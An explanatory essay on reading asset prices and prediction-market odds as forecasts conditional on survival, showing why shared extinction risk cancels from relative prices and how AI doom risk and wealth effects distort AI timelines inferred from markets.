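# Asset Prices as Forecasts Conditional on the Survival of the Financial System

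## What a market price forecasts, and what survival of the financial system means

Economists often use asset prices as forecasts. The price of an oil contract for next summer reflects what traders expect oil to cost then, and the odds on an election reflect each candidate's chances. In *What the markets really think about AI* (The Japan Times, 2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi proposed using asset prices to infer investors' beliefs about artificial intelligence. Investors risk their own money on what they believe, so if they thought AI might transform the economy, asset prices should reflect it.

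Market prices are hard to use as forecasts of human extinction, an outcome that some AI researchers take seriously. An investor who is sure the world will end next year can't buy any asset that would pay off if they were right. Shares, bonds, gold and bets are worthless when nobody is left to pay out the winnings or spend them. About all the investor can do is spend more this year. Market prices therefore describe the futures in which investors survive to collect. Economists disagree about whether prices also carry information about the chance that investors won't survive, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a price measures.

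### The pricing equation

A payoff is what an asset pays its owner at a given future date. A state is one way the future could turn out at that date, described fully enough to settle everything that affects anyone's income or wealth. Most payoffs depend on the state. For example, a share in a carmaker pays well in states where the carmaker thrives and nothing in states where it is bankrupt. A safe bond pays the same in every state.

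To decide what a payoff is worth today, an investor has to ask how likely each state is and also how useful money would be there. A hundred dollars matters more to someone who has just lost a job than to the same person after a promotion. The stochastic discount factor, M, captures this usefulness. It is the value today of one unit of consumption (the goods and services that money buys) in a given future state, per unit of that state's probability. "Stochastic" means only that M differs from state to state. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard result that ties the pieces together:

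V = E[M × Y]

Here V is the price today, Y is the payoff, and E is the average over all states, each weighted by its probability. The equation holds whenever there is no arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a riskless profit without investing any money. It holds even if investors cannot insure against every risk, although more than one M may then fit the prices of all traded assets.

Suppose that next year has two equally likely states, a boom in which people consume 25% more than today and a slump in which they consume a sixth less. Suppose also that people are not impatient, and that the benefit of an extra unit of consumption is inversely proportional to how much a person already consumes (economists call this logarithmic utility). M is then today's consumption divided by next year's, which gives 0.8 in the boom and 1.2 in the slump. An asset that pays $100 only in the boom costs 0.5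 × 0.8 × $100 = $40. One that pays $100 only in the slump costs 0.5 × 1.2 × $100 = $60. A safe bond that pays $100 either way is the two assets put together, so it costs $100. (All amounts are in dollars of constant purchasing power.)

### Why a price is not a plain probability

The chance of a slump in this example is 50%, but the prices, read as probabilities, put it at 60%. The extra ten points come from M, because investors pay more for money that arrives when they are short of it. The 60% is a risk-weighted probability, meaning the probability implied by a price, which gives more weight to states where money is scarce. It equals the state's probability times its M, divided by the sum of these products over all states, which for the slump is 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6). Economists usually call this a "risk-neutral probability", because an investor indifferent to risk would have to believe the 60%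 figure to pay these prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose work on interest rates comes up below, describe the same operation as reweighting the states by their marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit of consumption.

Home insurance shows the effect. A policy costs more than the average loss it covers, partly to pay for running the insurer, but people buy it because it pays out when their house has burned down.

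How far the two kinds of probability diverge depends on the event. The result of a cup final barely affects how much a country consumes, so M is about the same on average whichever team wins. The price of an event contract, which pays a fixed sum if a named event happens, should then be close to the plain probability. The gap could be much larger for AI. If AI made everyone several times richer, an extra dollar would be worth far less in that future than today, and prices would understate that future's probability. Recovering the plain probability from the price requires knowing M, which nobody observes directly, so any AI forecast inferred from market prices depends on a model of M.

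### Real interest rates and inflation-linked bonds

A safe bond isolates M better than any other asset because it pays one unit in every state, which reduces the pricing equation to V = E[M]. A share price can move because investors expect different profits or because M has changed, and the price alone is not enough to tell which. This is why Andrews and Farboodi concentrate on bonds.

People usually quote a bond by its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it matures. For a bond that makes a single payment of one unit after h years, the yield is V^(−1/h) − 1, which falls as the price V rises. A bond that costs $80 and pays $100 in ten years yields about 2.3% a year.

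The real interest rate is the return on a safe loan after inflation. Ordinary government bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so their yields combine the real rate with the inflation that investors expect. Inflation-linked bonds remove most of this problem because their payments rise with consumer prices. The American version is called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), and its yield measures the real rate fairly directly. Among the measure's flaws, Chow and colleagues mention compensation for risk, thin trading and oddities in how governments structure the bonds. Andrews and Farboodi add that the link to prices is imperfect and that even the US government could default. These errors are small compared with those from the older method, which estimates expected inflation with a statistical model and subtracts it.

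### Four ways a payoff can stop mattering

Finance textbooks assume that M is above zero in every state. If M were zero in some state, an asset that pays only in that state would be free, which looks like arbitrage. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the extreme outcomes people discuss for AI break this assumption. If a payment is of no use to anyone, nobody gains by getting it for free.

Extinction is the clearest case in which M is zero, as long as living investors place no value on money credited to accounts after everyone is dead. Post-scarcity, an abundance so great that extra money has no value to its owner, also sets M to zero, although everyone is alive and well. Under the logarithmic rule above, M falls to 0.01 if consumption rises a hundredfold, and it approaches zero as consumption keeps growing. True post-scarcity is the limit, and someone who still wanted a particular house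 by the sea, or money to give away, would not have reached it.

If people survive an AI takeover but lose their property, M could be very high, because even a loaf of bread might be precious to them. But the payoff Y is zero for every asset that anyone owned beforehand, so M × Y is also zero. The effect on prices is the same as that of extinction, so this report uses the word "doom" for both extinction and an AI takeover after which no human collects or can use any payoff.

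In the remaining case, courts and records collapse but people survive. M is again high, because people are poor. Shares and bonds pay nothing because nobody can enforce the claims, but stored food still feeds its owner. Collapse therefore makes some assets worthless and others more valuable, which neither extinction nor post-scarcity does.

All four differ from an ordinary disaster, in which many people suffer but the survivors still get paid. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh observed that recovery is possible after recessions, floods and wars, a feature so familiar that economists rarely name it. In such a disaster, consumption is low, M is high and safe assets keep paying, so the prospect of a disaster raises the price of safe assets today and lowers interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi trace this idea to work on rare disasters by the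 economists Robert Barro and Xavier Gabaix, and explicitly distinguish such disasters from extinction.

Adding a third state to the two-state example illustrates the contrast. The third state has a probability of 10%, boom and slump have 45% each, and M in boom and slump is unchanged. The table gives the resulting prices of a safe bond that promises $100 next year and of a store of goods that will be worth $100 next year if the owner still has it. In the last two rows, consumption halves in the third state, so M is 2 in that state.

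| Third state (probability 10%) | M in that state | Price of the bond | Price of the stored goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | $90 | $90 |
| Post-scarcity | 0 | $90 | $90 |
| AI takeover, all property lost | Possibly high, but nothing pays | $90 | $90 |
| Collapse of courts and records | 2 | $90 | $110 |
| Ordinary disaster, bonds still honoured | 2 | $110 | $110 |

A 10% chance of disaster thus raises the bond's price from $100 to $110, a real interest rate of about −9%, while a 10% chance of extinction lowers it to $90, a rate of about 11%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that investors act on the risk. They show that we can't predict how fear of a catastrophe will affect interest rates without specifying whether the catastrophe would leave creditors alive. The risk-weighted probability of the disaster is 18%, nearly double the unweighted 10%. The risk-weighted probability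 of extinction is zero, and would still be zero if the unweighted probability were 50%.

Survival (S) means the states in which an asset's owner collects the payoff and it still matters to them. The symbol s is the probability of survival to the payoff date. S concerns the financial system more than the human species, since it excludes post-scarcity and includes most wars. Normally, s is lower for a thirty-year bond than for a one-year bond because a longer wait leaves more time for something to go wrong.

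Published estimates of "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, do not translate directly into 1 − s. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The financial system might survive a loss of human control. And 1 − s includes the probability of post-scarcity, which p(doom) excludes.

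### How the question arose

The present debate began in January 2023 with an essay by Chow and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors worry about AI risk. Chow and colleagues argued that the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that either changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did or causes doom, ought to raise long-term real interest rates. Since those rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect such AI soon. This conclusion relied on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the view that prices already incorporate public information. They also allowed that markets might be wrong, in which case investors could make a great deal of money. They later turned the essay into an academic paper.

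A reply on the same site, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, objected that informed investors have no reason to bet on transformative AI, because the bet only ties up their capital until it is worthless. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) One commenter answered that many investors who expect such AI soon do bet on it by buying shares in AI companies, because they put weight on futures in which property rights outlast its arrival. The author agreed, and explained that the reply had adopted the essay's narrower scenario for the sake of argument. Much of that exchange is about how much of the future belongs in S.

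Andrews and Farboodi published statistical evidence in July 2025 in the first version of their study of bond yields around the release dates of AI models. Meanwhile, the economist Tyler Cowen kept pressing people who fear AI to turn their fears into forecasts that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had heard from such people was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", the maker of AI chips. They expect AI to transform the economy and see some chance that it then kills everyone, but the first belief matters more for investing.

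The subject reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public weeks later, and Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, considered what risk factors Anthropic and OpenAI might have to list for buyers of their shares. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that investors were mostly unconcerned. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) identified investors' real worries as overvaluation and how much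 of the economy now depends on AI spending.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether it makes sense to pay into a pension at such odds. On the reasoning above, a 10% chance of extinction before retirement reduces the value to the saver of the pension, and of every other asset that pays at that date, by a tenth. It may therefore be a reason to save somewhat less, but not to swap the pension for a different investment.

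## Why a risk shared by every asset drops out of relative prices

The pension saver's reasoning also applies to whole markets. A relative price is the price of one asset divided by the price of another, for example the number of ten-year bonds it takes to buy one share. Doom would make both the share and the bonds worthless. A higher probability of doom therefore makes both less attractive relative to spending the money now, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other, so their relative price stays the same.

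### The derivation

The pricing equation, V = E[M × Y], averages over all states. The average splits into a part for the survival states and a part for everything else:

V(Y) = s × E[M × Y | S] + (1 − s) × E[M × Y | not S]

The vertical bar means "given", so E[M × Y | S] is the average over survival states alone, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 100%. Outside S, either money is useless or the asset pays nothing, so M × Y is zero and the second part vanishes:

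V(Y) = s × E[M × Y | S]

Another asset, with a payoff Y′ at the same date, costs s × E[M × Y′ | S]. Dividing the one price by the other removes s:

V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M × Y | S] / E[M × Y′ | S]

The right side now contains only the size of the payoffs, the usefulness of money and the odds of different outcomes among the survival states.

Andrews and Farboodi derive this ratio in the July 2026 version of their paper, under the heading "Could the SDF Equal Zero?" (SDF is the stochastic discount factor). They assume only that M is never negative, and they average over the states where it is positive. This covers extinction and post-scarcity. Averaging over S instead also covers confiscation, where M may be high, as long as the owner loses every asset in the comparison. Andrews and Farboodi offer the ratio as a diagnostic for bond yields. If it changes, they argue, the cause can't be a change in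 the probability that M is zero.

The cancellation still holds under some changes in people's behaviour. If fear of doom leads people to spend more now, an extra unit of consumption today is worth less to them, which raises M in every future state by the same proportion and so cancels just as s does. If people also save so little that the economy ends up with fewer factories, survivors will be poorer. Under the logarithmic rule, this effect also cancels if consumption falls by the same percentage in every survival state, but relative prices can move if it falls more in some than in others.

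### A bond and a share over ten years

Suppose that people are not impatient and that everyone who survives the next ten years will consume as much then as today. Then M is 1 in every survival state, so there is no risk-weighting. A bond pays 1 in ten years. Given survival, a share in a company too small to affect anyone's overall consumption pays 3 with probability 25% and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

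If s is 0.8, the bond costs 0.80 and the share costs 1.20. If s is 0.99, they cost 0.99 and 1.485. In both cases, one share costs 1.5 bonds. Someone who knows the possible payoffs can infer the 25% from this ratio, since 1 + 2 × 25% = 1.5, but can't infer s. The 25% is the probability that the share pays 3 given survival. The overall probability that it pays 3 is 20% in the first case and 24.75% in the second, and this difference matters when inferring AI timelines from prices.

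The bond's yield, by contrast, is 2.26% a year when s is 0.8 and 0.10% when s is 0.99. In this example anyone could calculate s from the bond price alone, but only because M is known. In a world with no risk of doom where everyone expects to consume 25% more in ten years, M is 0.8 under the logarithmic rule, so the bond again costs 0.80 and the share 1.20. Nobody could tell that world from the dangerous one from these two prices.

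Economists therefore argue about yields by asking instead how people who fear extinction would save. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that extinction risk is an indispensable part of the rate at which people discount the future, whereas having children can offset some or all of the effect of a person's own mortality on that rate.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Chow and colleagues had the survival probability in their equations before Andrews and Farboodi wrote down the ratio. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the condition for a household to be content with its saving is:

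1 = β × δ × E[u′(C next period) / u′(C now)] × (1 + r)

Here β measures patience, δ is the chance of surviving to the next period, u′(C) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption, and r is the real interest rate. Since δ multiplies the whole expression, a lower chance of survival requires a higher r. Chow and colleagues apply the condition to a safe loan. A similar condition with the same δ holds for any other asset, and dividing one condition by the other would cancel δ.

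Investors reached a looser version by intuition. In 2008 Peter Thiel published an essay in the Hoover Institution's *Policy Review* about how investors should treat the risk of a "comprehensive collapse of the world economic and political system" (quoted in the blog post *Peter Thiel’s Optimistic Thought Experiment*, 2008). Another blog post, *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, reproduces the essay's central example. Globalization has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, in which case a business will be worth $100 a share, and the alternative is "too terrible to consider". Thiel wrote that the share should in theory be worth $10. But it will be worth $100 in every world where investors survive, so he asked whether it might make sense to pay up to $100.

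If s is 0.1 and M is 1, the share costs $10 in today's money. A safe bond that promises $100 at the same date also costs $10, so one share exchanges for one bond, as it would if success were certain. Someone who would otherwise spend the money on a holiday should therefore pay no more than $10 for the share, but someone who would otherwise hold the bond should be willing to give up its promise of $100 for the share.

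Professional investors mostly choose between assets, because their job is to divide up a pot of money while somebody else decides whether to spend it. This makes sense of advice that sounded absurd when it came out. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the strategist Peter Berezin put the chance of a "civilization-ending global nuclear war" within twelve months at 10%. His firm, BCA, still advised clients to stay bullish on shares over the same period, as The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed* reported. According to eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022), some outlets took Berezin to mean that shares would rise in a nuclear war, which he firmly denied.

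The cancellation supports Berezin if the alternative to shares is bonds or cash and the war either ends civilization or doesn't happen. The second condition is doubtful, because a year with a 10% chance of the end of civilization would presumably also have a sizeable chance of a smaller war that left investors alive with shares worth much less. That risk doesn't cancel, so it is a reason to own fewer shares.

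### Default by a single borrower

When only one borrower fails, other assets go on paying, so relative prices do reveal the risk. Traders can even buy and sell it separately, through a contract called a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, known as the spread, and the seller makes good the buyer's loss if the borrower defaults. Chow and colleagues use ten-year swaps on the debts of 62 countries to strip default risk out of government bond yields. They convert spreads into probabilities with an approximation:

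P(default) = 1 − exp(−S × T / (1 − R))

In this formula, S stands for the spread, not survival. T is the number of years, and R is the recovery rate, the fraction of the debt that lenders get back after a default.

The formula treats the spread as an insurance premium. If the borrower defaults with a yearly probability of λ, and each default costs lenders a fraction 1 − R of what they are owed, then a fair fee is λ × (1 − R) a year. Setting this fee equal to the spread S gives λ = S / (1 − R). The probability that a borrower with a constant yearly risk λ avoids default for T years is exp(−λ × T), and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. Chow and colleagues assume a recovery rate of 60%, so a spread of 0.5% implies that λ is 0.5% / 0.4 = 1.25% a year and that the probability of default within ten years is about 12%.

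This 12% is a risk-weighted probability, so it probably overstates the actual probability of default, because governments and companies tend to default when money is scarce. It is also conditional on survival. Doom would end both the buyer's fees and any compensation from the seller, so adding a yearly risk of doom shortens both sides of the contract equally and leaves the fair fee unchanged. A swap on US government debt could trade at the same spread whether traders put the chance of extinction within ten years at 1% or 20%.

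The comparison also works with bonds. Suppose this borrower issues a bond that promises 1 in ten years, and lenders receive any recovered money then. A 12% chance of losing 40% makes the bond worth about 5% less than the safe one. At an s of 0.8 the two bonds cost 0.76 and 0.80, and at 0.99 they cost 0.94 and 0.99. The percentage discount is the same at both values of s because it reflects only the borrower's own risk.

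Chow and colleagues acknowledge that using a single recovery rate for every country and year is a simplification, and that swaps in dollars may not match the default risk on bonds in local currency. But the direction of their results stays the same when they skip the formula and subtract the spread from the yield.

The Bolshevik government repudiated Russian government bonds in 1918, as Barro (2006) notes in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, and the revolution also threatened shareholders' property. Investors in Britain and the United States continued to collect returns, and Barro's series for shares and government bills (short-term government debt) in those two countries run from 1880 to 2004. Someone in London who owned both Russian and British bonds lost the Russian ones but could still spend the income from the British ones. Before the revolution, fear of repudiation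 therefore gave such a person a reason to accept fewer British bonds in exchange for each Russian bond.

Comparing Russian bonds with Russian shares would have been much less informative, because the revolution endangered both. Whether a risk is shared depends on which assets you compare. Repudiation threatened only part of an international investor's wealth, but it threatened nearly all the wealth of a Russian family with all its savings at home. Extinction is a shared risk for every investor, because nobody can be safe from it in the way the London investor was safe from the Bolsheviks.

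Events like these also distort the historical record, because economists usually have good data only for markets that escaped the worst. In Barro's model of ordinary disasters, looking only at periods without a disaster raises the measured extra return on shares over government bills by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which he considers moderate. Doom makes the selection complete, because only survivors can measure returns. In the ten-year example with s at 0.8, every surviving investor finds that the bond earned 2.26% a year, although its average return over all states, including those in which nobody collects, is zero.

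### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation requires that all payoffs occur on the same date and that M × Y is zero outside S for every asset and every owner who matters for the price. Reading the result as an economic forecast also requires that doom is equally likely in good and bad economic conditions. The table shows how far relative prices can move when one of these requirements fails. It keeps the assumptions of the ten-year example except where a row changes them. The probability that the ten-year bond pays is s.

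| What is compared | Ratio if s = 0.99 | Ratio if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share and bond, all requirements met | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Thirty-year bond and ten-year bond | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Stored food and bond, if the danger is a collapse of courts and records that halves consumption, so that M is 2 there | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| Share and bond, valued by an owner who would keep the share when others lose everything | 1.53 | 2.25 |
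| Share and bond, if doom comes only with an AI boom | 1.79 | 1.50 |

**Payoffs at different dates.** A thirty-year bond is exposed to twenty more years of risk than a ten-year bond. If the yearly risk is constant, a ten-year survival probability of 0.8 implies a thirty-year one of 0.8³ = 0.512. Dividing 0.512 by 0.8 gives 0.64, the chance of surviving years 11 to 30 given survival through year 10. The ratio of the two bonds' prices therefore does contain information about survival. In practice, it also depends on how rich and how impatient people will be at each date, which makes it as hard to interpret as a single yield.

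Ordinary shares have this problem too, because a company pays dividends for as long as it exists. Suppose survivors would discount the future at 3% a year and a share pays $1 every year forever. The share costs $32.22 if the risk of doom is 1% per decade and $18.78 if it is 20%. A ten-year bond that promises $1 costs $0.74 and $0.60 in the same two cases. The share is worth about 44 bonds in the safer world and about 32 in the more dangerous one, although doom wipes out both assets completely. A clean comparison would be between the bond and a claim on only the year-ten dividend.

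Extinction would wipe out the value of every asset, but most historical disasters hurt some assets more than others. In Barro's data, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation during the Great Depression (nine countries), while government bills gained 7.5% a year (eight countries). During the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18.0% (five countries). Fear of another depression should therefore make shares cheaper relative to bills. The effect of fearing another world war is less clear, because both do badly in one. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds and perhaps Swiss bank accounts would have kept more of their value in such times, so their prices relative to bills might be more informative about the risk of war.

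Barro's model goes further, because it contains the cancellation as a special case. He sets out to explain the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of bills. In simplified form, his result is:

equity premium = ordinary risk + p × (1 − q) × severity

Here p is the yearly probability of a disaster, q is the probability that the government defaults on its bills if one happens, and "severity" depends on how much output the disaster destroys and how much people dislike risk. Barro assumes that a default reduces the value of bills by the same fraction as the disaster reduces output. If q is 1, bills and shares always lose the same fraction of their value in a disaster, so the second term is zero and the probability of disaster affects the interest rate but not the premium.

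The cancellation is incomplete when q is below 1. Barro sets q at 0.4 because 25 of the 60 large economic contractions he studies involved partial default on bills, usually through inflation. In his main calibration, with companies carrying a typical amount of debt, raising p from 1.7% to 2.5% a year raises the premium from 5.4% to 7.8%. Lowering q to 0.3 while keeping p at 1.7% raises the premium to 6.3%. We therefore can't infer p from the premium without knowing q. Similarly, Barro argues that nuclear war would probably raise both p and q, so its predicted effect on the interest rate on bills is ambiguous.

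**Owners who would keep their property.** So far every owner has had the same prospects. Now suppose that a small group controls powerful AI, and that its shares still pay 3 in the 20% of futures in which everyone else loses their property. To the group, the share is worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.80 and the bond is worth 0.80, a ratio of 2.25. Everyone else still values the share at 1.5 bonds. The market price depends on how much money each side has. In their original essay, Chow and colleagues suggested treating asset prices, crudely, as a wealth-weighted average across investors. If the group owns a tenth of all wealth, this rule puts the share at 1.26, or 1.575 bonds.

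Disagreement about the odds has a similar effect even if nobody expects special treatment. Suppose half of all wealth belongs to people who put s at 0.99 and see a 10% chance, given survival, that the share pays 3. The other half belongs to people who put s at 0.6 and see a 40% chance. The first group would pay 0.99 for the bond and 1.188 for the share, and the second would pay 0.60 and 1.08. On the same crude rule, the bond costs 0.795 and the share 1.134, or about 1.43 bonds. That ratio implies a 21% chance of the high payoff, although the wealth-weighted average of people's beliefs is 25%. People who think survival less likely would pay less for any claim on the future, so their other beliefs have less effect on relative prices. If the second group also put s at 0.99, the implied chance would rise to 25%.

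If doom is more likely in some economic states than in others, the algebra still holds, but relative prices can depend on the risk of doom. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an AI boom, in which the share pays 3 instead of 1, and only AI capable of causing a boom could also cause doom. If half of the booms end in doom, the probability of survival, s, is 0.8. Of every 100 possible futures, 80 survive and 20 of those contain a boom, so the probability of a boom given survival is 25% and the share costs 1.5 bonds. If researchers then find a reliable way to make AI safe, all 100 futures survive and 40 contain a boom, so the share's price rises to 1.8 bonds solely because of news about doom.

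The diagnostic that Andrews and Farboodi propose therefore needs a qualification. A change in the probability of doom doesn't affect the ratio if it leaves the odds among the surviving states unchanged. This is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one with the same maturity, if doom has little to do with inflation, but a poor one for AI shares and bonds, because the technology that might make the shares valuable is also the supposed source of the danger.

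Event contracts have the same difficulty. The LessWrong post *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* notes that extinction would leave nobody to settle a bet, and infers that prices may overstate the probability of events correlated with survival. Prices also understate the probability of events correlated with doom. In the example with dangerous AI, a contract on a boom would trade at 25% of the price of a safe bond with the same payoff, although the unconditional probability of a boom is 40%.

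## How conditioning on survival distorts AI timelines read from prices

In the example where half of all AI booms ended in doom, a contract on a boom traded at 25% of the price of a safe bond, although the probability of a boom was 40%. Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive have the same problem if they are based on market prices. If AI is dangerous, the price of a bet on AI by 2035 leaves out some of the futures in which AI arrives by then but none of those in which it doesn't, so AI looks further off than traders believe it is.

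### From the price to the probability

Let a be the chance that transformative AI arrives by some date, and d the chance that it causes doom by that date if it arrives. Assume that nothing else can cause doom and, for now, that money is equally useful in every surviving future, so that M is 1. Then either AI doesn't arrive (probability 1 − a), it arrives and people survive (probability a(1 − d)), or it arrives and causes doom (probability ad).

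A contract that pays $1 at the date if AI has arrived is worth a(1 − d) dollars. A safe bond that pays $1 at the same date is worth 1 − ad. Call the ratio of the two prices q:

q = a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

This is the chance of AI given survival. To get back to a, multiply both sides by 1 − ad and collect the terms that contain a. That leaves q = a(1 − d + qd), so:

a = q / (1 − d + qd)

Suppose a is 50% and d is 40%. Of 100 possible futures, 50 have no AI, 30 have AI and survivors, and 20 end in doom. The contract costs 30 cents and the bond costs 80 cents, so q is 30/80, or 37.5%. The table gives q for other values of a and d.

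| Chance of AI by the date (a) | q if d = 10% | q if d = 40% | q if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.1% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| 75% | 73.0% | 64.3% | 23.1% |

A 10% chance that AI causes doom hardly affects timelines read from prices, since it shifts q by at most about three percentage points. At 90%, prices are nearly useless for estimating timelines. If AI were certain to cause doom, q would be zero even for someone who was sure that AI would arrive next year.

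The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

q / (1 − q) = (1 − d) × a / (1 − a)

The market odds of AI are the true odds multiplied by 1 − d, the chance of surviving AI. When AI is unlikely by the date in question, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so the price is too low by a fraction of about d. If d is 40%, for example, a 5% chance of AI is priced at 3.1%.

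The figure 23.1% appears twice in the table because it is consistent with both a 25% chance of AI that is mostly safe and a 75% chance of AI that nearly always kills everyone. The odds are 0.3 in both cases (one third times 0.9, or three times 0.1). Countless other pairs of a and d give the same result, and trading in the contract cannot distinguish between them. The value of d has to come from outside the market, such as from a survey of researchers or the reader's own judgement.

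People who publish estimates of AI risk often give the overall chance of doom by a date, which corresponds to ad, not to d. Calling this overall chance D, the correction is simpler:

a = D + (1 − D) × q

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. If all of that risk comes from AI, someone who shares his view should read a ten-year price of 37.5% as at least a 44% chance of AI within the decade.

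A modest error in probabilities can become a large error in dates. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it has arrived then reaches 50% after 13.5 years. If d is 40% for every date, the price doesn't reach 50% until that chance is 62.5%, which takes 19.1 years. If d is 90%, it takes nearly 47 years. A reader who took the date when the price reaches 50% as the market's median forecast would be more than five years too late in the first case and 33 years too late in the second.

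Other causes of doom complicate this less than one might expect. If e is the chance of doom when AI does not arrive, the odds formula becomes:

q / (1 − q) = (1 − d) / (1 − e) × a / (1 − a)

A nuclear war or a pandemic that is equally likely with or without AI cancels out. Only a difference in risk between futures with and without AI distorts the price, and it can do so in either direction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance that war derails the technology at 30%, given the earlier steps toward it, and suggested that a country might attack on learning that a rival had invented AGI. Most such wars would leave survivors, but one that ended civilization before AI had transformed the economy would count toward e and push q up.

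### Money that arrives when everyone is rich

Transformative AI could also make survivors much richer, which would lower M. Keep the three kinds of future from the example (50% no AI, 30% good AI, 20% doom), and suppose that good AI multiplies everyone's consumption by ten. Under logarithmic utility, M is 1 without AI, 0.1 with good AI and 0 in doom. The prices are then:

contract on AI = 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 = $0.03

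safe bond = (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1) × $1 = $0.53

The contract trades at about 5.7% of the bond's price, yet everyone in this market still puts the chance of AI at 50% unconditionally and 37.5% given survival. An observer who took the price at face value would conclude that they had almost ruled AI out.

Most of the error comes from the increase in wealth rather than the danger. If AI were completely safe and made everyone ten times richer, the contract would trade at 9.1% of the bond's price. The first table has the same figure for an even chance of AI that has a 90% chance of causing extinction and leaves any survivors no richer.

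In general, the market odds are the true odds multiplied by 1 − d and then by m, the value of a dollar in futures with good AI relative to its value in futures without AI. The value of m depends on how much richer people become and on how fast the value of extra money falls as they do, which economists call relative risk aversion. Relative risk aversion is 1 under logarithmic utility, and Andrews and Farboodi use 2 when they translate bond yields into growth forecasts. The next table keeps a at 50% and d at 40%.

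| Consumption after good AI, compared with no AI | Contract price as a share of the bond's, risk aversion 1 | The same, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1.25 times | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 times | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| 10 times | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 100 times | 0.6% | 0.006% |

Converting the price of a contract on AI into a probability takes only a manageable correction if AI turns out like earlier technologies and leaves people a quarter richer by the contract's date. But if AI makes people ten times richer, which is the kind of AI they most want to forecast, the correction depends so heavily on risk aversion that the price is almost useless for estimating the probability.

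M depends on how rich the winner is when the money arrives, so keeping the bets small doesn't help. Linking payouts to average consumption would work better. If the contract and the bond both paid ten times as much in a world where people consumed ten times as much, the larger payout would exactly offset the lower M under logarithmic utility, and the ratio would return to 37.5%. With a risk aversion of 2, the ratio would rise only to 5.7%.

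M also varies between traders. A translator who expects AI to cut their income by a third has an M of 1.5 in futures with AI, and would treat the contract as insurance. If such people set the price, the two distortions would nearly cancel, and the contract would trade at about 47% of the bond's price, close to the true 50%. Whether wealth pushes the price up or down therefore depends on who trades and how they expect AI to affect their own wealth, not only on how it affects the average person's.

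### Bets that pay before the danger

The contract considered so far pays on a fixed date, after any doom has already happened. But a contract could pay as soon as AI arrives. If AI arrives in March, the winner is paid in April, and doom comes three years later, then the winner has had three years to spend the money, so the bet was worth making even though everyone eventually died.

On a prediction market, the natural thing to compare such a bet with is the opposite bet. One trader pays 50 cents for "Yes", another pays 50 cents for "No", and whoever is right gets the dollar. The price of Yes is therefore already a relative price. In the standard example, Yes now pays in all 50 futures with AI and No pays in the 50 without it, so the price is 50% and the first distortion is gone. (Dividing by the price of a bond that matures at the deadline would now be a mistake. The bond is exposed to doom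 and costs only 80 cents, so the result would be 62.5%, which is too high.)

Doom might also come too quickly for early payment to help. Let g be the chance that AI-caused doom comes before the winner can collect and spend the money. The earlier formulas for the Yes price still hold, with d × g in place of d. In the standard example, the price is 37.5% if g is 100%, 44.4% if g is 50% and 49.0% if g is 10%.

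The value of g depends on how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish two kinds of scenario. In one, a superintelligent system carries out a single exceptional act, such as releasing a virus that wipes out humanity. The act needs to succeed only once, and its cost hardly matters, so it might happen within days of the system's creation or before anyone outside the laboratory knew the system existed. In the other, AI takes over so much ordinary work that it becomes dangerous. Building the chips, power stations and robots for that would presumably take years, long enough to spend the winnings from a bet.

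The event that triggers payment also matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an essay contest whose organizers defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to require systems already in use on a large scale. They stress that this is a much higher bar than inventing a superhuman but expensive AGI. A contract on the higher bar would measure what people care about, but it would settle when the danger was already present. If the contract instead paid on the first AGI in a laboratory, it would settle earlier but might not help much in predicting when the economy will change.

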